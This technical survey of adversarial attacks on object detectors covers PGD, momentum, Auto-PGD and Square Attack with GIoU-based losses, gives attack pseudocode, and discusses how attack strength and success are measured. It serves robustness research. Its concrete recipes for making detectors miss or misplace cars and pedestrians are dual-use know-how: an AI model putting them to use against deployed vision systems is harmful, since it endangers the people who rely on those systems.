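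Matching again at every step catches such replacements, but the loss can then jump or omit an object entirely. If all the candidates on a car change their label to "truck", same-class matching finds no pair for the car, and the car stops contributing to the gradient. The attack has changed the car's label but no longer works to keep it wrong, so the next steps, aimed at other objects, may restore the label "car".

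If PGD reuses a detector's training code, it often matches predictions to target boxes again at each step, even if the attacker doesn't intend it. YOLOv10's training procedure ranks candidate predictions by a combination of class score and IoU, so the selected set changes as the attack changes the predictions.

As a compromise, Li, Xu and colleagues choose the original candidates on the clean image and keep their boxes as a fixed list. In each iteration, they match each box on the list to the new candidate that fits it best by overlap and score. This also works for two-stage detectors, whose proposals have no fixed positions. The attack stops early once the predictions for every true box have turned into background, which saves iterations on easy images.

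### Random starts, momentum and Auto-PGD

A random start adds noise within the budget before the first step. If the loss is based on clean predictions, the noise moves it off its minimum. The noise also lets the attack try different routes. An attack with restarts runs several times from different starting points and keeps the most harmful result for each image.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images from two small classification datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at different perturbations, but their final losses were very similar. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not find much better perturbations than PGD. That result concerns a smooth classification loss on small images. A detector loss that jumps when matches change could easily have more bad stopping points, so restarts may matter more for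 detectors.

An attack called "PGD" may or may not use a random start. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) includes one in its definition of PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, also count attacks that start from the clean image as PGD.

Momentum makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, update a running total g and then step along its sign:

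g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇ₓ L / ‖∇ₓ L‖₁

The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next iteration, and μ = 0 gives ordinary PGD. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, stops an iteration with a large gradient from dominating the total. Suppose μ is 1 and a pixel's normalised gradients over three iterations are +1, +1 and −1. The running totals are 1, 2 and 1, all positive, so with a step of 2 the pixel moves up three times, from 120 to 126. Without momentum it would end at 122.

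Dong and colleagues found that momentum helped mainly in transfer. Perturbations made on the classifier Inception v3 fooled it every time with or without momentum, but on a different network, Inception v4, momentum raised their success rate from 22.8% to 48.8%. On a detector, momentum could smooth out the jumps caused by changing matches, but it would also keep pushing the perturbation for a few steps in a direction that suited a box no longer in the loss.

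Auto-PGD, from Croce and Hein, adjusts the step size automatically, so the attacker sets only the number of iterations. The step starts at 2ε, enough to move a pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other. With 100 iterations, the algorithm checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step was not halved at that check. After each halving, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far. Each update uses momentum, combining 75% of the new move with 25% of the previous one.

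Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 classifiers trained to resist attacks. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers. The average gain was small. The classifiers kept 54.0% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the PGD version that was most often strongest. Auto-PGD's main advantage is that its step size doesn't have to be tuned for each new network.

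Auto-PGD needs care with a GIoU loss because it compares loss values between iterations. If the loss covers only matched final boxes, making the detector miss a car can lower it. Auto-PGD would treat that step as a failure and could later return to an image where the detector still found the car. Computing the loss over a fixed set of raw candidate boxes avoids this, as does adding a penalty for unmatched true boxes to the value that Auto-PGD compares.

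### What researchers have run on detectors

Published attacks on detectors mostly use plain PGD with a fixed step. Choi and Tian attacked YOLOv4 through its CIoU box loss. Xu, Huang and Pan attacked YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN in *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness* (2020). Li, Chen and Hu tested SSD, Faster R-CNN and other detectors in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023), with separate attacks on the classification loss, the box loss and both combined.

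| Study | Budget (levels of 255) | Step size | Iterations | Furthest a value can travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and Tian | 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 1 | 10 | 10 levels |
| Xu and colleagues | about 7.7 | ε/k | k = 1, 3, 5 and 10 | ε |
| Li, Chen and Hu | 8 | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |

The last column, the step size times the number of iterations, shows how much an attack can make up for steps in the wrong direction. In the ten-step attack by Xu and colleagues, a pixel that takes one wrong step ends at most 80% of the budget away from its original value. With the settings of Choi and Tian and a budget of 8, a pixel can still reach the edge of the budget after one wrong step, but after two it ends at most 6 levels from its original value. With the settings of Li, Chen and Hu, a pixel can cross the whole range from −ε to +ε twice.

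Xu and colleagues report the average precision over their four attacks, with 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps. This understates what an attacker can do, because they can pick the strongest of the four. If the scores were 30, 20, 15 and 10, the average would be about 19, even though the strongest attack reduced the score to 10.

The step size can determine whether a defence appears to work. Li, Chen and Hu tried steps of ε/10, ε/4, ε/2 and ε, and ε/4 worked best. Earlier studies had used a step equal to ε, which, from a clean start, can only leave a pixel at −ε, 0 or +ε from its original value (apart from clipping at 0 and 255). A defence called AARD, which uses an extra network to distinguish clean images from attacked ones, had a reported AP50 of 41.5 under an attack on the classification loss. Li, Chen and Hu attacked the released model with the same budget of 8, changing only the step size, and its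 AP50 was 0.7, compared with 1.3 for an undefended detector. They found that AARD's extra network reacted only to large perturbations, so several small updates could get past it.

Attacks on detectors can also start from a random point inside the budget, as Zhang and Wang's do when they generate attacked images for training. Li, Xu and colleagues use the Adamax optimiser, which includes a kind of momentum because it keeps a running average of gradients. Auto-PGD is rarer. Li, Chen and Hu considered AutoAttack, a test suite that combines two versions of Auto-PGD with Square Attack and one other method, but decided against it because it runs slowly on detectors and some of its parts only make sense for classifiers. That objection applies to the suite as a whole, whereas Auto-PGD on its own needs one forward and one backward pass per iteration, like ordinary PGD, so there is little reason not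 to try it with a box loss.

### Pseudocode

The version below computes gradients on raw candidates and uses the final boxes to choose which image to keep. The reference boxes R are either human labels or the detector's predictions on the clean image.

```
input: image x, detector f, reference boxes R,
       budget ε, step α, iterations T, runs N

best_image ← x;  best_score ← −∞

repeat N times:
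    δ ← random values between −ε and ε
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 255) − x

    for t = 0 to T:
        C ← raw candidates from f(x + δ)
        D ← boxes left after threshold and NMS on C

        score ← sum of (1 − GIoU) over one-to-one
                same-class matches between D and R
                + 2 × number of unmatched boxes in R
        if score > best_score:
            best_score ← score;  best_image ← x + δ

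        if t = T: end this run

        M ← selected same-class pairs between C and R
        if M is empty: end this run

        loss ← sum of (1 − GIoU) over M
        g ← gradient of loss with respect to δ
        δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)
        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 255) − x

return best_image
```

The score includes the penalty for missing boxes, which has no gradient but helps to choose between images. If a step happens to make the detector miss a car, the attack keeps that image even if the detector finds the car again after later steps. Computing the score adds little time because it uses candidate boxes that the network has already produced.

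A run of T iterations needs T + 1 forward passes and at most T backward passes. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, which has 4,952 images, 20 iterations without restarts require up to about 99,000 backward passes. Five runs per image would require up to about half a million.

### Settings that a report must state

Two studies can run quite different attacks and both describe them as "PGD with ε = 8". A reader needs at least the following details to repeat an attack or compare it with another.

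- The budget, with its norm and scale. Winter and colleagues found that ε in one attack, EBAD, limits the final perturbation, while in another, CAA, it only limits each step. A third, OSFD, produced a largest change of 7 with ε set to 5. Detectors usually resize their input, so the report should also state whether the limit applies before or after resizing.
- The step size, and any rule that changes it during the attack.
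- The number of iterations, and whether the attack returns the last image or the best one. Croce and Hein warn against judging an attack's strength by its number of iterations, because with a fixed step the loss soon levels off.
- The starting point and the number of restarts, including how the attack chooses between runs.
- The matching rule. This covers whether the loss uses raw candidates or final boxes, how many it takes per object, whether it repeats the matching at each step, and what happens to true boxes without a match. For final boxes, the confidence and NMS thresholds belong here too.
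- The reference boxes. Li, Xu and colleagues used human labels for their main results, but report that clean predictions made the attack stronger. AP50 fell to 2.1 instead of 5.9 on the detector TOOD, and to 4.3 instead of 5.2 on S²A-Net, a detector for aerial images.

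## How is Square Attack run against a detector without gradients?

Square Attack changes a random square of the image, submits the result to the network, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2020) designed it for image classifiers. It is a form of random search, an optimisation method that dates from 1963 and uses no gradients.

### The steps

The L-infinity version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour channel, the attack picks +ε or −ε at random and adds it to every pixel in the stripe. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to such stripes. The attack then repeats the following steps until it succeeds or runs out of queries.

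1. Take the current side length h from a fixed schedule.
2. Choose a random position for a square of h × h pixels inside the image.
3. For each colour channel, pick +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every value in the square.
4. Clip each value to within ε of its original value, and to the range from 0 to 255.
5. Submit the new image and compute the loss from the output.
6. Keep the new image if its loss is strictly better than the best so far. Otherwise, return to the previous image.

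The factor of 2 in step 3 lets a new square overwrite the earlier perturbation. Suppose a pixel value was originally 120 and the budget is 8, so the stripes have moved it to 112 or 128. Adding 16 and clipping to the budget gives 128 in both cases, and subtracting 16 and clipping gives 112. Every value therefore stays at the edge of its budget throughout the attack, except where the limits of 0 and 255 prevent it. PGD with a step of 2 needs four steps to reach that edge.

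Square changes work well against convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. A filter responds most strongly when the change covers its whole window. If the attack changes 36 pixels and the filter is 3 × 3, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete filter windows, a 4 × 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2 × 18 strip contains none. This argument covers only the first layer. It should carry over to most YOLO networks because they are also convolutional.

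Using one sign per colour channel also matters because many of the changes would cancel out within a filter window if each pixel in the square had its own random sign.

### How large is the square?

If the image has width w and height H, the side length is

h = √(p · w · H), rounded to the nearest whole number

where p is the fraction of the image that the square covers. Andriushchenko and colleagues start with p = 0.05 for their L-infinity attack on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. With 10,000 queries, they halve p at queries 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. For a different number of queries, they rescale the schedule, so with 4,000 queries the third halving comes at query 80.

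The table shows this for a 640 × 640 image. The last column gives the chance that a randomly placed square touches a 100 × 100 pixel object in the middle of the image.

| From query | Fraction p | Side in pixels | Chance of touching the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 143 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 101 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.0125 | 72 | 9% |
| 200 | 0.00625 | 51 | 6% |
| 2,000 | 0.00156 | 25 | 4% |
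| 8,000 | 0.0002 | 9 | 3% |

Large squares make coarse changes early on, and small ones refine them later, much as a gradient method might shorten its steps.

These sizes assume that the detector processes the image at 640 × 640. If the attacker submits a 1,280 × 1,280 image and the detector shrinks it by averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, a square 143 pixels wide becomes about 72 pixels wide. Neighbouring stripes with opposite signs cancel out if they fall in the same block. An attacker who doesn't know the detector's input size may lose much of the benefit of the striped start.

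### The L2 version

Under an L2 budget, a change in one place leaves less of the budget for the rest of the image, so the attack can't just overwrite a square with the largest allowed change. It starts with a 5 × 5 grid of tiles, each containing a pattern with two peaks of opposite sign that fades with distance from them. At each step, the attack picks two square windows at random. It erases the perturbation in the second window and uses the freed budget in the first, where it mixes a new two-peaked pattern into the existing perturbation.

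L2 lengths combine through their squares. Suppose the perturbation in one colour channel has length 3 in the first window and 4 in the second, and no budget is left over. After the step, the first window has length √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the second has length 0, so the total L2 length is unchanged. The acceptance rule is the same as before.

An L2 budget from classification needs rescaling for larger images. Andriushchenko and colleagues used a budget of 5 on ImageNet. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, the usual size for ImageNet classifiers, that budget changes each colour value by about 3.3 levels out of 255. On a 640 × 640 image, it changes each value by only about 1.2 levels.

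### Results on classifiers

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 10,000 queries and an L-infinity budget of 0.05, or about 13 on the 0–255 pixel scale. It fooled ResNet-50 on every image the classifier had labeled correctly, using 73 queries on average. SignHunter, the closest competitor on average queries, needed 129. On VGG-16-BN, the median was one query, so the striped start alone was often enough.

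Changing parts of the attack showed which ones mattered. On ResNet-50, scattering the changed pixels at random instead of grouping them in a square raised the average number of queries from 73 to 339. Using separate random signs within the square raised it to 153, and replacing the stripes with random noise raised it to 91.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a study of defences for classifiers, still described Square Attack as "very powerful and query-efficient" and reported that it needs a few dozen queries. The number of queries depends heavily on the perturbation budget. The supplement to *Square Attack* reports an average of 652 queries on ResNet-50 with a budget of 4 levels, although the attack failed on only 0.3% of images.

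### Replacing the loss

For a classifier, Square Attack minimises the margin loss, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a cat picture scores 4.0 for "cat" and 2.5 for "dog", the margin is 1.5, and the attack keeps a square that lowers it to 1.2. A negative margin means another class scores higher than the correct one. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes how attacks of this type use the sign of the margin to test for success.

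Against a detector, the attacker replaces the margin with the sum of 1 − GIoU over matched boxes, plus 2 for each true box without a match. The attack now keeps a square if this total rises. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

Square Attack only compares the loss before and after a change, so it doesn't need a gradient. The attacker can therefore run the complete detector, including the confidence threshold and NMS that PGD can't differentiate through, and compute the loss on the final boxes. If the best box on a car weakens and another candidate replaces it, the new box appears in the next output and is included in the loss. The penalty for missing boxes gave PGD no gradient to follow, but here it counts like any other part of the loss. The same code also works on an NMS-free detector.

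With plain IoU, the search would reach a plateau once a box had left its object. GIoU still rewards moving the box further away.

The new loss has no natural stopping point. A loss of 2 might mean that one car is missing or that ten boxes are each slightly off, so the attacker has to add a separate test for success. Liang and colleagues, who adapted Square Attack to detectors with a loss built on IoU and scores, set a strict goal: every final box must either have the wrong label or overlap each true box with an IoU below 0.5. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) uses an easier goal for its patch attack, which succeeds once the class with the highest score on the clean image is gone.

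The stricter goal takes many queries. On the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN, the version of Square Attack that Liang and colleagues ran averaged 3,786 queries, with a limit of 4,000. The perturbation budget was 0.05, the same as in the ResNet-50 test, where the average was 73 queries. The two averages are not quite comparable, because the classifier average counts only successful attacks, while the detector average seems to include runs that reached the limit, since one of the weaker attacks in the same comparison averaged exactly 4,000.

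### What the attacker has to read

To compute the GIoU loss, the attacker needs the coordinates and label of each final box. They also need reference boxes, which they can get with one query by submitting the clean image first.

Score-based attacks on classifiers use the class scores, while decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. *Random Logit Scaling* notes that some score-based attacks succeed with dozens of queries where decision-based ones need thousands, because the label alone doesn't show whether a failed attempt came close.

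A detector's output lies between a classifier's full scores and its label alone, as Liang and colleagues observe. It usually includes only the predicted class's score for each box, so the attacker can't compute the classifier's margin loss, which also needs the runner-up's score. But the box coordinates can change gradually, unlike a classifier's label. Even if a detector returns no scores, the attacker can see that a new square shifts a box by 6 pixels instead of 4 and keep that square.

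Confidence scores still help the attacker, because the GIoU loss does not measure confidence. If a square lowers a car's confidence from 0.90 to 0.40 without moving its box, the attack discards the square, even though it brought the car much closer to going undetected. An attacker who can read scores could add a small term to the loss that rewards lower confidence.

Liang and colleagues use a loss that rewards lowering a box's IoU while its score is at least 0.90, and lowering its score when it is below 0.90. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* offers some support for combining IoU and scores. Its patches, trained on YOLOv3, did not benefit from a loss that used IoU alone, and adding scores made them transfer better. However, the IoU-only version used randomly chosen predictions. In a query attack on final boxes, the detector has already removed the low-scoring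 ones, so leaving scores out of the loss should do less harm.

### One image, two cars

In an example street image, two cars are each 100 pixels wide. Car A's box has already shifted sideways by 10 pixels and car B's by 20. When a box shifts sideways by s pixels without changing size, its car contributes 2s/(100 + s) to the loss.

| Image | Shift of A | Shift of B | Loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
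| Current | 10 | 20 | 0.182 + 0.333 = 0.515 | |
| First new square | 30 | 5 | 0.462 + 0.095 = 0.557 | keep |
| Second new square | 34 | 0 | 0.507 + 0 = 0.507 | discard |

The attack keeps the first square because the sum rises by 0.042, although car B's box has moved back towards its correct position. Both boxes still have an IoU above 0.5, so AP50 has not changed.

The second square moves car A's box enough to drop its IoU below 0.5. Under AP50, the detector now misses car A, the first real damage in this example. But car B's box has returned to its exact position, so the sum falls and the attack discards the square.

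Suppose that a third square makes car B disappear and leaves car A's box at a shift of 30. The loss rises to 0.462 + 2 = 2.462, so the attack keeps the square. If a later square brought car B's box back to its correct position, only car A would contribute to the loss. Its contribution is at most 2, which is less than 2.462, so the attack would discard that square. A penalty of 2 is therefore useful if the attacker wants cars to vanish, but an attacker who wants displaced boxes would need a smaller one.

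An attacker who cares mainly about AP50 could count the boxes that are still correct and use the GIoU sum only to break ties. The attack would then have kept the second square.

### Why detection is harder for random search

The two-car example shows one difficulty with sharing a single perturbation among several objects. A square that helps against one object can undo progress on another, and the sum reflects only the net effect. The supplement to *Square Attack* describes a similar problem in targeted attacks on classifiers, which try to force one particular wrong label. With the margin loss, the strongest competing class changed from one iteration to the next. Andriushchenko and colleagues suspected that the changes to the image tended to cancel out, so they switched to a loss that involves all classes. A GIoU sum also involves every matched box, but the matches can still change between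 queries.

This competition should weaken as the squares get smaller. A square of 143 pixels can cover parts of two neighbouring cars, while one of 9 pixels mostly affects a single object. But smaller squares also miss every object more often. In the example from the size table, only about 3% of the squares touch the object after query 8,000, so about 58 of the last 2,000 queries would affect it.

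A square placed on the background can still affect a detection, because detectors also use an object's surroundings. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) searched for small sets of pixels that are enough on their own to produce a detection. About 62% of these sets extended outside the object's box. In one case, changing only pixels outside the box removed the detection of a cake, but its confidence was only 0.27, so a small drop may have been enough. Changes outside the box also removed detections less often than changes inside it, even though the pixels were already known to be important. A random background square is less likely to remove a detection than changes to those chosen pixels.

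An attacker can restrict the squares to the area around the detected boxes. When Liang and colleagues did this on Faster R-CNN, mAP under attack fell from 28 to 26. They observed that even without the restriction, the perturbation gradually gathers around the objects as queries increase, presumably because squares elsewhere rarely improve the loss. This may partly explain why the gain was modest.

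The shape of the loss also makes the attack harder. The supplement to *Square Attack* shows that a classifier's margin falls gradually over many queries, with few large drops. But a loss on final boxes can stay exactly flat for a long time, for example while the attack tries background squares or lowers a box's confidence without removing the box. If the detector rounds coordinates to whole pixels, small box movements don't change the loss either. When a box disappears, the loss jumps by up to 2.

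Accepting ties as well as improvements would let the search move across flat regions of the loss, but these moves could raise confidence as easily as lower it, because the loss is the same either way. Where the detector provides confidence scores, it is better to use them.

The starting fraction p may also need more careful tuning on detectors than on classifiers. On ResNet-50, the attack averaged fewer than 140 queries at every value from 0.0125 to 0.4. For the harder targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues used a smaller p of 0.01, which makes the starting square 64 pixels wide on a 640 × 640 image. A similarly small p may suit images full of small objects.

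Results may also vary more between random seeds on detectors. Over ten runs with different seeds, the attack averaged 72 queries on ResNet-50, with a standard deviation of 2, and 299 queries on a digit classifier trained to resist attacks, with a standard deviation of 47. If detectors behave like the digit classifier, a single run per image is an unreliable way to compare two attacks.

### Estimating gradients from queries

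A query attacker can also try to reconstruct the gradient that PGD would use. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) does this with natural evolution strategies (NES). The attack adds a small amount of random noise to the image, subtracts the same noise in a second query, and compares the two losses. *Output Randomization* (2021) gives the estimate, which can be written as

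g = 1/(2mσ) · Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

Here uᵢ is a random noise image, σ sets the strength of the noise, and m is the number of pairs. If adding uᵢ gives a higher loss than subtracting it, that pair shifts the estimate g towards uᵢ. The attack then takes an ordinary PGD step along the sign of g. ZO-SignSGD also estimates a gradient from queries and steps along its sign.

With 50 pairs, each step uses 100 queries, so a budget of 4,000 queries allows 40 steps. Square Attack can try almost 4,000 squares with the same budget. Comparisons between these attacks should therefore count queries rather than iterations.

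The gradient estimate also depends on the loss changing smoothly. Suppose the losses in most pairs of noisy images differ by about 0.001 because the boxes barely move. In one pair, a car's confidence drops below the threshold in only one of the two images, and the losses differ by 2. That pair has about 2,000 times the weight of any other, so the estimated gradient is almost a copy of its noise image. The next step may well remove the car, but it contains hardly any information about the other objects. If the detector rounds its coordinates, the losses in many other pairs may not differ.

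*NATTACK* (2019) found that NES worked better against some classifiers than others, and suggested that less smooth network outputs made its gradient estimates unstable. A detector's final output is even less smooth, because NMS and the confidence threshold add and remove whole boxes.

SignHunter looks only for the signs of the gradient, not its size. It divides the image into a coarse grid, tries +ε and −ε on the blocks, keeps the changes that improve the loss, and then refines the grid. Square Attack is similar in practice, since it also makes changes at the full budget and keeps the ones that improve the loss. The main difference is that Square Attack can place a square anywhere, while SignHunter's blocks lie on a fixed grid.

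Liang and colleagues ran all four attacks using their loss on 100 COCO images, with a limit of about 4,000 queries. The table gives the mAP of Faster R-CNN and two one-stage detectors, ATSS and FCOS, after the attacks.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN | ATSS | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 54 | 54 |
| NES | 49 | 52 | 53 |
| ZO-SignSGD | 49 | 52 | 52 |
| SignHunter | 39 | 40 | 27 |
| Square Attack | 28 | 23 | 21 |

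NES and ZO-SignSGD barely affected the detectors. SignHunter did much better, and on FCOS it came fairly close to Square Attack. This fits the idea that large changes work better than small noise when the output is uneven. But the sample was only 100 images, and part of the gap isn't specific to detection, since Bandits, a more refined method of gradient estimation, needed an average of 727 queries on the classifier ResNet-50, while Square Attack needed 73.

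Gradient estimation has the practical advantage that all 100 queries for one NES step can run at the same time, because none depends on the result of another. In Square Attack, each query depends on whether the previous square was kept, so the attack can take longer on a slow remote service even when it needs fewer queries.

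## How is the strength of an attack on a detector measured?

Researchers measure an attack by how much it damages the detector's output, how many queries and how much time it needs, and how visibly it changes the image. Different measures of damage can give conflicting results even for a single image.

### One image, two verdicts

Suppose a detector finds all three cars in an image. Each box has an IoU of 0.8 with its car, and the confidences are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. The detector also reports a false car with a confidence of 0.15. A displacement attack moves the second car's box until its IoU is 0.45, without changing its confidence. A confidence attack instead leaves the box in place and lowers its confidence from 0.90 to 0.20.

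| Image | AP50 | Boxes above 0.25 confidence | Mean confidence on the three cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Displacement attack | 0.56 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Confidence attack | 1.00 | 2 | 0.67 |

Under AP50, the displaced box is a false positive, ranked second by confidence. Precision is 1 when the detector has found one car and 2/3 when it has found two. It never finds the third, which contributes 0, so the average is 0.56. The number of boxes with a confidence above 0.25 doesn't change, because the displaced box is still there and still labelled "car".

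The confidence attack, by contrast, hides the car from a user who sets the threshold at 0.25 but leaves AP50 at 1.00. The weakened box drops to third place among the predictions but stays ahead of the false car, so every correct box still ranks above every wrong one.

AP uses confidence only to sort the boxes, as *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) pointed out. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) illustrates this with two sets of predictions that have the same AP because they contain the same boxes in the same order, even though their confidences differ. An attack that cut every confidence to a quarter of its value would leave AP unchanged, but a detector with a threshold of 0.25 would then report nothing.

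The order does matter when false boxes rank above correct ones. In an example from *Beyond mAP* (2022), a detector makes ten predictions for ten objects, and one is false. AP is 0.90 if the false box has the lowest confidence and 0.81 if it has the highest. If the false car in the example above had a confidence of 0.30, the confidence attack would lower AP50 to 0.92. The ranking covers the whole test set, so the drop in AP from a weakened box depends on the false boxes in all the other images.

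The confidence attack can leave AP unchanged only if the evaluation keeps low-scoring boxes. The usual COCO procedure keeps boxes down to a confidence of 0.001. If the evaluator first removed all boxes below 0.25, AP50 would fall to 0.67.

*Fluently Lying* (2026) proposes measuring this disagreement with the Quality Corruption Index, which is the percentage fall in mAP minus the percentage of boxes that the attack removes, counted at a confidence of 0.25. In the example, the index is +44 for the displacement attack and −33 for the confidence attack. *Fluently Lying* reports that the two percentages usually rise and fall together on ordinary neural-network detectors, but it found an index of +63 on one detector of a different kind, at a budget of 8 levels.

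Some studies report confidence directly. *ARMOR* (2026), a defence against patches that hide cars from aerial detectors, uses the average confidence on true objects as its main measure and adds AP to account for false detections.

### Is a displaced box a failure?

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* argues against using mAP as a safety measure because mAP can fall when a box's IoU drops below 0.5, even if the model still detects the object. On this view, the displacement attack did no real harm.

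This objection matters for a GIoU attack, which may work mostly by moving boxes. A box with an IoU of 0.45 is good enough for an alarm that only has to detect whether a person is present, but perhaps not for a vehicle that estimates distance from the box's position and size.

*One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) makes nearly the opposite criticism, that AP takes too little account of how well boxes fit. Both criticisms are fair, because AP50 can exaggerate a small change in a box's IoU that crosses its threshold and miss a larger change that stays above it. For a GIoU attack, it would help to report AP50 with the average IoU of the remaining boxes and the number of objects left without a box.

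A fall in mAP can also be absolute or relative. If one detector falls from 90 to 45 and another from 40 to 30, the first loses 50% of its mAP and the second 25%, but the first is still more accurate under attack. The relative fall therefore describes the attack's effect but doesn't show which detector is better.

### What counts as a success?

The definition of attack success rate varies between studies. Chow and colleagues use a different rate for each type of error. For vanishing attacks, it is the share of objects detected in the clean image that the detector misses after the attack. For mislabeling, it is the share of objects detected in the clean image that receive the attacker's chosen label. For fabrication, it is the share of images in which the detector reports at least one additional false object, regardless of how many.

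*Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (2021), which introduced the attack CAA, judges each attack by one chosen object, regardless of what happens to the others. The attack succeeds if the detector predicts the target label for that object with an IoU above 0.3.

Definitions of success for vanishing attacks also differ in how many objects must disappear. Nguyen and colleagues describe DPAttack, which succeeds on an image only if it suppresses every box. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, require only that one person disappear. If an attack hides one of ten people in a photograph from the detector, its success rate on that photograph is 0% by the DPAttack definition, 100% by Xu, Wang and Lu's, and 10% if counted per person.

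Crowded scenes also carry more weight when success is counted by object rather than by image. Suppose a test set has one photograph of a lone pedestrian and another of nine people. An attack that hides only the lone pedestrian has a success rate of 50% per image and 10% per object. An attack that hides only five of the nine people has a success rate of 50% on both measures, under the one-person rule for images.

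### Separate scores for location and label

*Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) reports separate rates for true objects without a confident box, confident boxes that lie on no object, and boxes that lie on an object but have the wrong label. It sets both the confidence threshold and the IoU threshold to 0.5. These rates show which error an attack causes, but they depend on the confidence threshold.

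Winter and colleagues propose two scores for the same purpose. AP_loc is AP with all classes merged into one, so a box on a car counts as correct even if its label is "truck". The Classification Success Ratio (CSR) is the fraction of all true objects for which the most confident box with sufficient overlap has the correct label.

CSR depends partly on localisation failures, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of them. Suppose there are ten objects. CSR falls to 0.6 whether an attack hides four of them and leaves the other six labels correct, or mislabels four and hides none. AP_loc falls to about 0.6 for the vanishing attack but stays at 1 for the mislabelling attack, so the two scores should be read together. Dividing by the number of objects that still have a box would give a purer measure of labelling.

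The two scores still don't distinguish a displaced box from a missing one, because both count a car as lost once its box drops below an IoU of 0.5. ShiftAttack, which aims to displace boxes, uses a more specific success rate. As Winter and colleagues describe it, the attack succeeds when the object has no correct box left but a badly placed box with the same label still overlaps it by a set amount. A GIoU attack could use the same rule.

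### The cost of an attack

A query attack is more efficient if it needs fewer queries to the detector. The comparable measure for a gradient attack is the number of iterations, although one gradient gives the attacker far more information than one list of boxes.

An attack's speed matters if the attacker has to perturb live video. Nguyen and colleagues cite a requirement of at least 10 frames per second for detecting fast objects such as traffic. At that rate, an attack that computes a new perturbation for every frame has at most 0.1 seconds for each one. Many attacks take seconds or minutes, so they suit stored images better.

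There are several ways to measure the size of the change besides the L2 and L-infinity norms. L0 counts the changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changed. The Structural Similarity Index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the original and changed images, and equals 1 when they are identical. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network trained for classification and measures the distance between their internal features. It is 0 for identical images, and a higher value should mean a more visible difference.

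These measures can rank the same perturbations differently. Winter and colleagues measured two mislabeling attacks, CAA with its parameter ε set to 10 and EBAD with its own ε set to 30. CAA made the larger change by L-infinity, with a largest pixel change of about 44 levels on average, compared with 30 for EBAD. But EBAD made the larger change by L2 and by LPIPS, with an LPIPS of 0.40 compared with 0.13 for CAA.

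Winter and colleagues measured eight perturbation settings and found that, with one exception, a larger L2 length went with a higher LPIPS. They suggest that L2 may therefore be a better limit than L-infinity for keeping changes hard to see. When they inspected the images themselves, perturbations with an LPIPS below 0.2 were hardly visible, while those above 0.3 left visible artefacts. They didn't test this with a panel of viewers, and LPIPS varied considerably between images under the same attack.

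### How the test can change the ranking

Some images are much easier to attack than others. Xu, Wang and Lu ran PGD and the vanishing attack from *TOG* on YOLOv8s, with up to 500 iterations per image. The easiest images took only a few iterations, and the hardest took more than a hundred. Mostly the same images were hard for both attacks. On the driving dataset BDD100K, the hardest fifth of images for PGD and the hardest fifth for *TOG* overlapped by 71%, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

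A test on easy images can give two attacks nearly the same success rate even if one is much better on hard images. The choice of images can also change the clean score. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) tests about 120 pedestrians on whom the detector is most confident, so the detector's clean AP is 100%. A fall from that level is hard to compare with a fall on a full test set, where the detector makes mistakes even without an attack.

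The confidence threshold can have an even larger effect on an attack's success rate. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measured this rate at several thresholds. Its attacks are physical, but the threshold also affects how many successes are counted for digital attacks.

| Detector | Success at threshold 0.1 | Success at a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2% | 83.8% at 0.7 |
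| YOLO26s | 40.7% | 67.9% at 0.7 |
| YOLO-World | 11.1% | 23.1% at 0.4 |
| Grounding DINO, Tiny | 4.5% | 81.2% at 0.4 |

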